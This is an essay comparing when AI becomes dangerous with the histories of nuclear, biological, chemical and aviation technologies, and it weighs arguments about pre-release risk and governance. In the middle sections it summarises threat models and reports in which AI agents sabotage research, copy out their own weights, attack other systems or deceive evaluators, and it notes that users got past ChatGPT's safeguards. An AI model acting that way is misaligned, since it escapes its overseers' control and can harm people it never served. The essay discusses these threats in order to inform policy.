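# Is Early-Stage Risk Distinctive of AI? A Comparison with Nuclear, Chemical, Biological and Other Dual-Use Technologies

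## What early-stage risk means and how to date it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a dual-use technology, meaning people can use the same systems, and the same knowledge of how to build them, for good or harm. The same is true of nuclear physics, industrial chemistry, microbiology, genetic engineering and cryptography. Most of these have a longer record of warnings, accidents, weapons and laws than AI has, and people who want to govern AI often look to that record for guidance. Some of them say that earlier technologies became dangerous only once they were mature and widespread, whereas AI is dangerous from the start of its development. If they are right, the older cases may be poor guides.

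Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) raised this comparison in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. In an appendix, they listed chemicals, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology as cases worth studying, and asked "What unique challenges, if any, does AI pose as a dual-use technology?" They left that question for further research, and they considered only deliberate misuse, not unintended harm. Any answer depends on how one defines "dual use" and "early", and on the year from which one starts counting.

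### Narrow and wide senses of dual use

In its narrow sense, "dual-use" describes things with both a civilian and a military use. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of European Union law on these exports, defines dual-use items this way and includes software and technology. In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) looked for the origin of the phrase. The earliest use they found was in a 1993 American government report on weapons of mass destruction, whose writers already took the idea for granted. Dual-use items existed long before the phrase did. Medieval bowmen, for example, used their bows for both hunting and war.

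The wide sense of "dual use" covers anything with both beneficial and harmful uses, whoever uses it. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* (2022), a study of how AI research passes between civilian and defence laboratories, describes a recent shift towards this sense. Miller (2018), in *Concept of Dual Use*, gives gain-of-function research as a reason for the shift. He prefers a definition that requires only that the harm be large in scale, whether or not it involves a weapon. In gain-of-function research, biologists make an organism more dangerous in order to understand a threat better. Such research could endanger a great many people even if no army is interested in it.

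The choice matters because it determines which technologies can be compared with AI. Under the narrow sense, the natural comparisons are nuclear physics, chemistry and aircraft. That sense excludes an accident with a laboratory virus and a fraudster's use of AI to imitate a voice. The wide sense includes all of these, but also nearly everything else. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the report by Brundage and colleagues, raises the objection that nearly every technology is dual-use, from sharp sticks and fire to gene editing and airplanes. If sticks count, AI is not the only technology to be dangerous from the start, since a sharp stick could wound someone on the day it was first sharpened.

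Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, argued that flagging every item with some possible bad use would make the category "unmanageably large". He counted an item as dual-use only if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will improvise a weapon with it. The item's main purpose must also be something other than weapons. Under this definition, whether an item is dual-use depends on the time and place. Scissors, for example, are dual-use in an airport between the security screen and the baggage hall, and Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, because people make bombs from it.

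Forge excluded nerve gas from dual-use technologies because it has no good use, though it needs guarding for other reasons. By the same logic, the atomic bomb isn't a dual-use technology, but the nuclear physics behind it is. Nuclear physics is a fairer comparison for AI than the bomb is, because AI is a general tool and the bomb is a weapon.

His definition is also too narrow, because it still depends on weapons. It leaves out Miller's laboratory organism and loss of control, meaning harm from an AI system that acts outside its developers' intentions. Governments have not agreed on whether "dual-use" covers such cases. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief, notes that the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, called certain general-purpose models "dual-use" partly because they might one day copy themselves, while the EU's AI Act doesn't apply the term to AI models. A comparison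 that includes genetic engineering and AI accidents therefore needs the wide sense of the term, along with Forge's requirement that the danger be a live one. The label should not imply a judgment for or against a technology. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue that it describes what people could do with a technology and can't by itself settle whether developing it is right.

### Three readings of "dangerous from the start"

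The sentence "AI is dangerous from the start" can mean at least three things, and people who repeat it often slide between them.

- **Early warning:** somebody described the danger before the technology worked, as the physicist Leo Szilárd did for nuclear energy.
- **Early harm:** the technology did damage in its first, immature forms, as face-swapping software did in late 2017, when people used it to make fake pornographic videos ("deepfakes").
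- **Pre-release risk:** the danger arises while the developer is still building, testing or privately using the technology, as when a virus under study infects a laboratory worker.

A technology can fit one of these but not another. X-rays caused early harm without early warning. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them by accident in 1895, so nobody could have described their dangers beforehand, yet people working with them were reporting burns within months. With bombing from aeroplanes, the warning came long before the harm. Diplomats tried to ban it before aeroplanes existed, and the first bombs fell years after the first flight. A laboratory may also run a serious risk for decades without an accident, in which case there is pre-release risk but no harm.

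The three also leave different kinds of evidence. Warnings survive in print, but historians tend to cite the ones that came true and forget the rest, which makes foresight look better than it was. Serious harm usually leaves victims and records. Pre-release risk is the hardest to establish from outside, because the developer may be the only one who knows how close a test came to going wrong. A thin record of danger inside laboratories might mean there was little danger, or that nobody published it.

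### Four dates and a worked example

Four dates make the first two readings easier to test. The warning date is the year of the first specific warning, the demonstration date is the year of the first working version, the harm date is the year of the first serious harm, and the rule date is the year of the first binding rule. The gap from warning to demonstration measures how much notice people had. The gap from demonstration to harm measures how long the technology worked before it did serious damage, so a short gap means early harm. The gap from harm to rule measures how far the law lagged, and it is negative where the law came first. Testing for pre-release risk also requires checking whether a given harm happened inside the developer's own organization.

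Bombing from the air has all four dates, in an unusual order.

| Date | Bombing from the air |
|---|---|
| Warning | 1898: Russia proposes a ban |
| Rule | 1899: the Hague declaration, in force from 1900 |
| Demonstration | 1903: the Wright brothers' powered flight |
| Harm | 1911: an Italian airman drops bombs in Libya |

In December 1898 the Russian government circulated a programme for a peace conference at The Hague. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, one suggested topic was a ban on discharging projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by similar means". Armies had used balloons on a small scale in earlier wars, and many people speculated about what aircraft would do in future ones. The conference adopted the ban in July 1899, together with a declaration on poison gas. The text held by the International Committee of the Red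 Cross, *Declaration (IV,1)*, extends to "other new methods of a similar nature", which was broad enough to cover aeroplanes, first flown four years later.

The warning came five years before the first powered flight, and the rule took effect eleven years before the first bomb was dropped from an aeroplane, but the rule still failed. It ran for only five years, to September 1905, and applied only in wars between states that had accepted it. On 1 November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire over Libya, the Italian airman Giulio Gavotti threw small bombs by hand from his aeroplane. The party list in Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, from the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Italy was bound from 1900 to 1905 and that the Ottoman Empire signed, but it shows no Ottoman ratification. The ban therefore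 wouldn't have covered a war between the two even if it had still been in force.

The conference powers renewed the ban in 1907, this time until the close of a third peace conference. Overheid.nl's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* does not list Italy among the parties, and the Ottoman Empire again signed without ratifying. France, Germany, Japan and Russia, all bound by the first declaration, also stayed out of the second. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified it. The third conference never met, so the 1907 declaration is formally still in force, with very little effect. Delegates who wanted a permanent ban won a more modest change at the 1907 talks. They got the words "by whatever means" added to an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns, so that it would cover attack from the air.

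Even these dates are open to argument. If we start with balloons rather than aeroplanes, the demonstration date falls well before 1898, and the Russian proposal no longer counts as an early warning. A stricter reader might date "serious harm" from the raids on cities in the First World War rather than from a few hand-thrown bombs. And if a binding rule has to bind the states that fight, no such rule existed in 1911.

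### Where a technology begins

Dating is even harder for broader technologies, because people disagree by decades about when they began. "Nuclear technology" might start with the discovery of radioactivity in 1896, the discovery of fission (the splitting of the uranium nucleus) in 1938, or the first bomb test in July 1945. Depending on the choice, the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 came forty-nine years, less than seven years, or three weeks after the start. The same event can therefore serve as evidence that nuclear danger arrived slowly or almost at once. Whether Szilárd's warnings from the 1930s count as early also depends on the start date, since they came before the discovery of fission but a generation after the discovery of radioactivity.

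AI is no easier to date. Brundage and colleagues date the field to the 1950s. Others would start in 2012, when a neural network (a program that learns from examples through layers of simple connected units) won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present wave of investment. Still others use "AI" to mean large language models, the text-producing systems that reached a mass public with ChatGPT in late 2022. The deepfakes of 2017 appeared about sixty years into AI by the first count, five years in by the second, and before AI had begun by the third.

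The choice of start dates can bias the comparison, deliberately or not. If a writer dates nuclear technology from 1896 and AI from 2022, AI appears to have become dangerous remarkably fast. Dating AI from the 1950s and nuclear technology from 1945 reverses the result. The obvious remedy is to compare the same stage in each field, such as the founding of the science or the arrival of a usable product. But deciding which stages match takes judgement, and it is far from clear that 2012 was to AI what the discovery of fission was to nuclear physics.

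AI also lacks a single demonstration date, since its abilities have arrived at different times. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that image recognition accuracy had risen from about 70% to 98% in roughly five years, while much of robotics had changed far less. One could therefore separately date each danger, such as voice imitation, automated hacking or loss of control. That is more exact, but it can make harm seem to come earlier. If the technology is defined as "software for swapping faces in videos" rather than "AI", harm follows the first working version almost immediately, and definitions this narrow would make nearly any technology look dangerous from the start. The safest approach is to calculate the gaps from more than one starting point and rely only on findings that hold for each.

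### Why early risk would matter: the Collingridge dilemma

The timing of danger matters for policy because people can prevent a technology's bad effects only if they know about them and can still change course. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that these two conditions seldom hold together. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, he went on, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), on the global governance of AI, treats this problem as the question of when to act.

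If AI's dangers appear early, the dilemma is less severe. A credible early warning tells people what they need to know while the technology is still easy to change. Early harm does the same with firmer evidence, but only after someone has suffered. Pre-release risk is harder to handle, because rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would come too late to prevent a laboratory accident. However, inspecting a few developers is much easier than policing millions of users. If AI is dangerous from the start, governments would therefore also have an unusually good chance to act in time.

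There is evidence that AI follows the ordinary pattern instead. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), citing earlier scholarship, reports that generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) spread faster than policy could follow, and that many of its risks became apparent only after wide deployment. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI in critical infrastructure, where people may recognise the damage only after it is done. It adds that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable and wanted controls that adapt as evidence comes in. These late discoveries are compatible with early warnings about other dangers, because people may have foreseen catastrophe in outline and still missed the particular harms that appeared first.

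The Hague declarations suggest that early knowledge of a danger does not guarantee support for a ban. The delegates of 1899 had foreseen the danger, and nobody had forgotten it by 1907. But according to lagen.nu's account, progress in flight had made many states, especially the great powers, more reserved about a ban. Collingridge argues that a technology becomes hard to change once society has built itself around it, but in 1907 no army yet owned an aeroplane.

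## The case that AI is dangerous from the start and earlier technologies were not

Many people want early rules for AI, just as the delegates at The Hague wanted a rule on bombing from the air before aeroplanes existed. Some argue that AI needs such rules more than earlier technologies did. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made a well-known version of this claim to a meeting of American state governors in July 2017. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) quotes him calling AI "a rare case where we need to be proactive in regulation, instead of reactive". In e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he says that rules normally come only after bad things have happened. He contrasted AI with car accidents, aeroplane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food.

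None of those is a weapon or a laboratory hazard, and other people who make the claim also tend to choose mild comparisons. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contrasts frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, with other software and most other AI. The boldest contrast comes from 25 researchers, including Bengio and Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI. Their 2024 paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, claims that advanced AI far outstrips other technologies in its potential to act and develop ideas on its own, progress explosively, behave adversarially and do irreversible damage. But most of that list concerns how bad AI could become rather than how early the danger starts.

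No single text makes the whole case. Critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that people worried about AI share no standard argument to answer. There are at least four separate arguments that AI is distinctive, and someone can accept one and reject the rest. Each combines a premise about AI with one about earlier technologies, and its supporters usually spend far more effort on the first.

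### The people who built AI have warned about it

1. The people who created modern AI have warned that it could cause a catastrophe.
2. They know the technology well and often profit from it, so their warnings carry unusual weight.
3. The creators of earlier dangerous technologies gave no comparable warnings before the harm came.
4. Therefore people learned of AI's dangers at an earlier stage than they did with other technologies.

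There is plenty of evidence for the first premise, that AI is dangerous from the start. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, personally puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 50%. The piece is from the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superhuman AI. More than 300 AI scientists signed a public statement on the risk in 2023. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now warn about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger.

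Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. It adds that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that week, warning that AI's own builders sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it.

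Most of these warnings concern future systems, although the employees fear models that already exist inside the companies. Whether a warning counts as early depends on which technology it is measured against. Hinton began warning the public in 2023, before superintelligence but long after deep learning had been shown to work. A neural network from his own laboratory had used the method to win the image-recognition contest of 2012. Supporters of the argument can also cite Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, who raised similar worries in the 1950s and 1960s.

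The third premise is the weak one, and the companion website doesn't assert it. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for past efforts that resembled AI safety work, in which people tried to prevent a danger about fifteen years ahead, with little scientific support and little chance to learn from feedback. Szilárd was a reasonably good match. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, foresaw its use in explosives and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. Other physicists took little interest for at least five years. Given this example, the premise can claim only that warnings from the creators of earlier technologies were rarer or less widely shared, not that there were none.

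### A model can do harm before its release

1. An AI model can do serious harm while its developer trains, tests or privately uses it.
2. A bomb or a poison gas does serious harm only when somebody uses it as a weapon.
3. Therefore AI carries a pre-release risk that earlier dangerous technologies did not.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives the fullest defence of the first premise. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, objected to safety policies centred on testing models shortly before release. It argued that such testing suits cars and toys because their main risk is to the customer, whereas a powerful AI model can endanger people who have never used it. METR described three ways this could happen.

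Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run their own copy. Employees could use an unreleased model for their own ends without anyone outside the company knowing it exists. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step direction, could also pursue goals its developers did not intend. METR suggested that such an agent might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or recruit human helpers, and that some of this could happen during training.

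METR argued in a footnote that a company can end the risk from public use by withdrawing a model, and the risk from internal use by switching it off. The risk of theft, however, remains for as long as the company keeps the weights, even if nobody runs the model again. On this view, a developer creates a hazard as soon as it finishes training a model.

Writing in January 2025, METR mostly described what powerful models could do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety lab Apollo Research, also looked ahead. It argued that companies would use their most advanced future systems internally before anyone else had access. This has since become ordinary practice. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside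 oversight.

Theft is also partly a present danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several major developers added safeguards to new systems in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the systems would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The unprotected versions existed inside the companies first, and a thief who took the weights could remove many of the safeguards. But the report stresses that nobody knows how much AI raises the overall risk from such weapons.

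OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a test in July 2026, so loss of control is no longer purely theoretical. Catastrophic loss of control is still a forecast. Prothom Alo quotes Amodei as worrying that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

METR rejects the premise that earlier technologies were not dangerous from the start. It notes that society already requires strong security from researchers who study dangerous pathogens and from developers of nuclear technology, long before anyone deploys the results, and it wants the same for AI. METR contrasts AI with ordinary products and cites these dangerous technologies as precedents. Anyone who uses its argument to separate AI from nuclear physics or microbiology must therefore find separate support for the premise that METR rejects.

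The case is easier to defend if it rests on a narrower premise, that AI's distinctive danger is that a system may work against the precautions around it. Nuclear and chemical weapons do not pose this danger. An unfinished bomb may leak radiation or explode by accident, but it won't try to escape containment. Microbes are a harder case. A virus has no plans, but once it has infected a laboratory worker, it can spread through a city without anyone choosing to use it.

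### The builders do not understand what they build

1. People had to understand earlier dangerous technologies before they could build them.
2. AI developers can build powerful systems without understanding how they work.
3. Therefore AI can become very dangerous while its science is immature, a stage at which earlier fields were still fairly safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI, unlike earlier technologies, is dangerous from the start. Their argument depends on the claim that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. According to Lawfare's review of their book, engineers arrange billions of numbers into repetitive mathematical structures, and a fairly simple procedure then adjusts those numbers over months as it processes trillions of words. The result works, but engineers can't read it line by line as they can ordinary software. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from If Anyone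 Builds It, compares the field to alchemy before chemistry because AI practitioners get results without a theory that explains them.

Even some critics of the book accept this part. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* agrees that people won't be able to design models that predictably follow human instructions or values, though it draws different lessons. Anderljung and colleagues also write that a language model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, can improve suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. If they are real, a developer may not know that a model has acquired a dangerous skill until somebody tests for it, and testing can't cover every skill.

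On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares treat disagreement among experts as another sign of immaturity. They suppose that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked a global catastrophe, whereas the three Turing laureates split two to one on superintelligence. In most fields, they argue, such disagreement is reassuring. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, an observer could safely guess that they weren't about to destroy a city, because nobody can build a nuclear bomb without understanding it in detail. But if physicists could "grow" ever larger bombs while still arguing about how they worked, their disagreement would not be reassuring, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's view AI developers are in that position.

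The comparison with the Manhattan Project has two weaknesses. The figure of 100 out of 100 is a guess, not a survey result, and the two groups face different questions. Almost anyone would agree that a world war fought with hydrogen bombs would be a catastrophe, and most AI scientists would probably agree that a hostile superintelligence would be one too. Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether building a superintelligence would go wrong in the first place. Disagreement among experts doesn't prove the book's thesis, a point conceded on the website. Barnett and colleagues complain more broadly that the book relies on theoretical arguments, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence.

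The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the argument from the builders' warnings. That argument works only if the creators of earlier technologies said little about the danger, but in this comparison the makers of the bomb all agree that it was dangerous. One could resolve the conflict by separating the scientists who discovered the physics from those who later built the weapon. But Amodei and Altman lead companies that build AI, so they would then be comparable to the bomb's makers, and their warnings would look much less unusual.

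Chemistry is a problem for the premise that earlier technologies were not dangerous from the start. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, tells how Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy and suffered mercury poisoning, and how the engineer Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with lead that he insisted was safe. People have often made dangerous things that they did not understand. For the argument to work, the premise has to be the narrower claim that no earlier field could threaten a whole society before its scientists knew what they were doing.

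Developers poorly understand present AI systems, but the catastrophe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would come from a superintelligence that nobody has yet built. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that developers would have no chance to try again after the first failure. In a review of the book, Adler compares building superintelligence to a mission to Mars. Rocket engineers have precise methods and can try again after a crash, but on the book's account, AI developers would have neither advantage.

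### AI spreads like other software

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them quickly and cheaply.
2. Earlier dangerous technologies spread slowly, because they needed rare materials, large plants or scarce expertise.
3. Therefore research and proliferation (the spread of a dangerous technology to more people and states) are hardly separate stages for AI.

More writers make this argument than any of the others, and they usually compare AI with nuclear technology. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls speed of spread the key difference between them, since nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that moving weapons or an entire nuclear programme to another country takes a lot of physical work. It adds that states can renounce particular steps, such as enriching uranium, and still use nuclear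 technology peacefully. AI has no such dividing line, because a system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

A 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons made an early version of this argument. It warned that, unlike nuclear weapons, they "require no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials" and would become cheap and ubiquitous (quoted in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, 2016). *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the contrast to biochemical technology, which it describes as highly centralized in a few countries.

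Anderljung and colleagues collected examples of how long AI capabilities took to spread:

| Model | What happened next | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces | Its developer put it online, and fake social media accounts used its pictures within the year | Immediate |
| LLaMA, a language model shared with approved researchers | Users posted the weights on public websites | About 1 week |
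| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers tried to recreate it for under $600 | About 3 months |
| GPT-3, a language model | A rival company built a stronger one | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Other researchers released a model of similar ability | About 2 years |

They caution that these cases may not be typical and that some were harmless. All of them concern systems that already exist. The two fastest involved copying a model whose weights the developer had already shared with outsiders. When others had to build a comparable model themselves, it took them between three months and two years. Research and proliferation therefore merge once outsiders have the weights, but a developer that keeps its weights secure still has some time before others build a comparable model.

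AI has low barriers to entry for people who use or copy a model, but not for those who want to build the most advanced ones. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, while running a finished one cost far less. A criminal or a hostile government could avoid the training cost by stealing a model, and Anderljung and colleagues point out that theft can happen before release. The argument from copying is therefore strongest when combined with METR's.

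The premise that earlier technologies spread slowly fits uranium very well, but it fits encryption and microbes badly. Encryption programs, like AI models, are software that people can copy, and microbes reproduce themselves. Comparing AI only with nuclear weapons therefore makes its spread look unusually fast, because nuclear weapons are the slowest of these technologies to spread.

### Rules on development, before proof of harm

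People who hold these views generally conclude that rules should cover how companies develop AI as well as what they sell, and that governments should not wait for a disaster before adopting them. Anderljung and colleagues want regulators to intervene throughout a model's life, with safety standards, registration and possibly licences. METR wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and to secure their existing model weights before developing more powerful models. Bengio and colleagues would give outside auditors access from the start of a model's development and require developers to show that their plans keep the risks acceptable.

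Another argument for acting before harm is proven is the speed of AI progress. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature that waits for clear evidence of harm may therefore regulate models that companies have already replaced.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work permanently inside AI companies. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei's reason, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developers train it and how well they can see what it is doing.

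Supporters of early rules disagree about release, which many of them see as the moment when the danger spreads. Amodei's later proposals for legislation include a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build a stronger one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the wait but would require the company to release the model publicly during it, because he thinks public use would help developers correct its faults. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* provides some evidence for this view, reporting that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, despite thorough pre-launch testing. If dangers often come to light only after release, AI fits the Collingridge dilemma in the usual way, even if other dangers are present much earlier.

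AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also starts from a deep difference between AI and nuclear technology, but reaches a less hopeful conclusion. It warns that the nuclear analogy leads people to expect too much from government efforts to stop models from spreading. Because models are easy to copy, early control is more urgent but also harder to achieve.

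Much of this programme doesn't depend on AI being different from earlier technologies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI brings risks "like many technologies before it", and still wants developers to slow down. If a model can do serious harm inside a company, that is reason enough for rules on development, whether or not the same was true of viruses or reactors. The historical contrast matters more when governments decide whether to copy older rules. Bengio and colleagues emphasise that advanced AI is unique, but they borrow from aviation, medical devices and defence software when they propose that developers carry the burden of proof.

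## Two cases against the claim

People who deny that AI is unusually dangerous from the start give two opposite reasons. Some say that the atomic bomb and the engineered virus were also dangerous from the start. Others say that AI isn't dangerous from the start at all, because its serious harms come slowly and through use. Both groups conclude that AI isn't special. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, explains why that conclusion matters. If AI were unlike anything before it, two centuries of technological advance without widespread job losses or social collapse would be less reassuring. ITIF finds no good evidence that AI is so different. But how reassuring that history is depends on which earlier technologies one compares AI with. The first group compares it with weapons and pathogens, and the second with electricity and the personal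 computer.

### Early danger is ordinary

The atomic bomb is the obvious counterexample to the idea that earlier technologies gave no early sign of danger. The philosopher Toby Ord says the bomb's importance "was known from the start", and Szilárd's secret patent supports him. But the warning looks less early if one counts from the discovery of radioactivity rather than from the start of work on the bomb, which is what Ord was describing.

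In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) write that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable existential risk from early in their development, citing the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Those attacks proved that one bomb could destroy a city, but the few bombs that existed in 1945 could not have ended civilisation. That danger came with the much larger Cold War arsenals. Nuclear weapons therefore did early harm, though on a far smaller scale than people later feared.

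The misuse of civilian technology is also older than AI. Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office, in an essay for the Observer Research Foundation, writes that the problem is "not unique to AI" and that governments have long experience with it. He describes a 2022 case in which researchers took a machine-learning model built to help chemists avoid toxic drugs and adapted it to look for poisons instead. Within six hours it had suggested 40,000 toxic molecules. The researchers publicised the result to show how easily someone could misuse such a tool. Nobody was hurt, and a list of molecules is far from a weapon, but the hazard arose during the research itself, as it does with a laboratory virus.

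Ovink adds that AI may be harder to manage than earlier dual-use technologies, partly because it spreads easily and private companies want to protect their code. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI and nuclear weapons both depend on scarce inputs (advanced chips and processed nuclear fuel, respectively), but AI lacks a sharp line between civil and military use. These differences affect how hard the danger is to control, but they give no reason to think it appears sooner.

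Genetics may offer a closer precedent than nuclear physics. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) likens generative AI to the genetic engineering of the 1970s, when biologists briefly halted some experiments around the time of the Asilomar conference. The paper compares that halt with the open letter of March 2023. The letter asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, but unlike the biologists, the AI companies did not stop.

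Grinbaum and Adomaitis want to apply "dual use research of concern", a category from biology, to AI. It covers research that could reasonably be expected to produce knowledge or products that threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. An American advisory board set out seven criteria for the category, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis translate each into AI terms. A pathogen that evades detection becomes a model whose behaviour is hard to predict or detect, and a pathogen that can infect new kinds of host becomes a cheap model that lets new kinds of people mount attacks. Some translations are loose, since a virus that infects more species has little in common with a program that more people can afford. But the category applies to research, before there is any product to sell. Grinbaum and Adomaitis hold that the potential for misuse is "always present in the model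 itself", even if the user is unaware of it.

They also consider the obvious objection that harmful microbes exist in nature, whereas people build AI systems. They respond with the bird flu research published in 2012, in which scientists altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The scientists made these variants, which had not existed in nature, to prepare for a pandemic, but their work also raised the risk of one.

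Grinbaum and Adomaitis think the parallel with nuclear science is weaker, because nuclear materials are scarce and language models are increasingly easy to build. One of their examples is Alpaca, a cheap imitation of ChatGPT that Stanford researchers built by refining a model Meta had already paid to train. They also concede that the biological rules work largely through government research grants, which the main AI companies don't need.

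If the argument is right, AI is still dangerous at an early stage, but so were several earlier technologies. METR assumed this when it cited pathogen laboratories as a model for AI companies. The precedents also come from a small group of technologies, and others, such as the telephone and the sewing machine, have no such record. A supporter of the original claim can therefore fall back on the weaker claim that AI is unlike most technologies.

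### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the opposite case in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute released in April 2025. By "normal" they don't mean minor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, because both transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They divide the progress of such a technology into four parts:

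1. Invention: researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation: companies turn those methods into products and applications.
3. Adoption: a person, team or firm decides to use an application.
4. Diffusion: use spreads through society, and workplaces, habits and laws change to accommodate it.

Invention can be fast. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but took more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers had to expand their trials slowly. Diffusion can take longer still. Electric generators did little for productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around them. Generative AI seemed to spread much faster, and 40% of American adults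 were using it by August 2024. But most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

One case against the claim is that risk enters mainly in the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor see both benefits and risks as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals the model used was a prescription for antibiotics, which usually meant that a doctor already suspected an infection. The flaw arose in development, but it could not hurt a patient until a hospital relied on the tool.

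Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about misuse. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a persuasive email to an employee of a large company. The model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because it doesn't see the criminal's list of targets or plans for the stolen password. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training. Grinbaum and Adomaitis, by contrast, locate the potential for misuse in the model. The two views are compatible if Grinbaum and Adomaitis are describing what a model makes possible and Narayanan and Kapoor are describing when somebody gets hurt. But Grinbaum and Adomaitis's view supports regulating research rather than use, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would put the rules.

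Loss of control is harder to fit into this scheme. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no organisation would give a system that much power before it had proved reliable in less important work, and that a system that interpreted its goal so literally would fail those early trials. If a robot tried to steal paperclips because it had been told to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

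A deceptive system could pass the early trials and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can tackle before and after release. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. They compare this risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before later measurements resolved the uncertainty.

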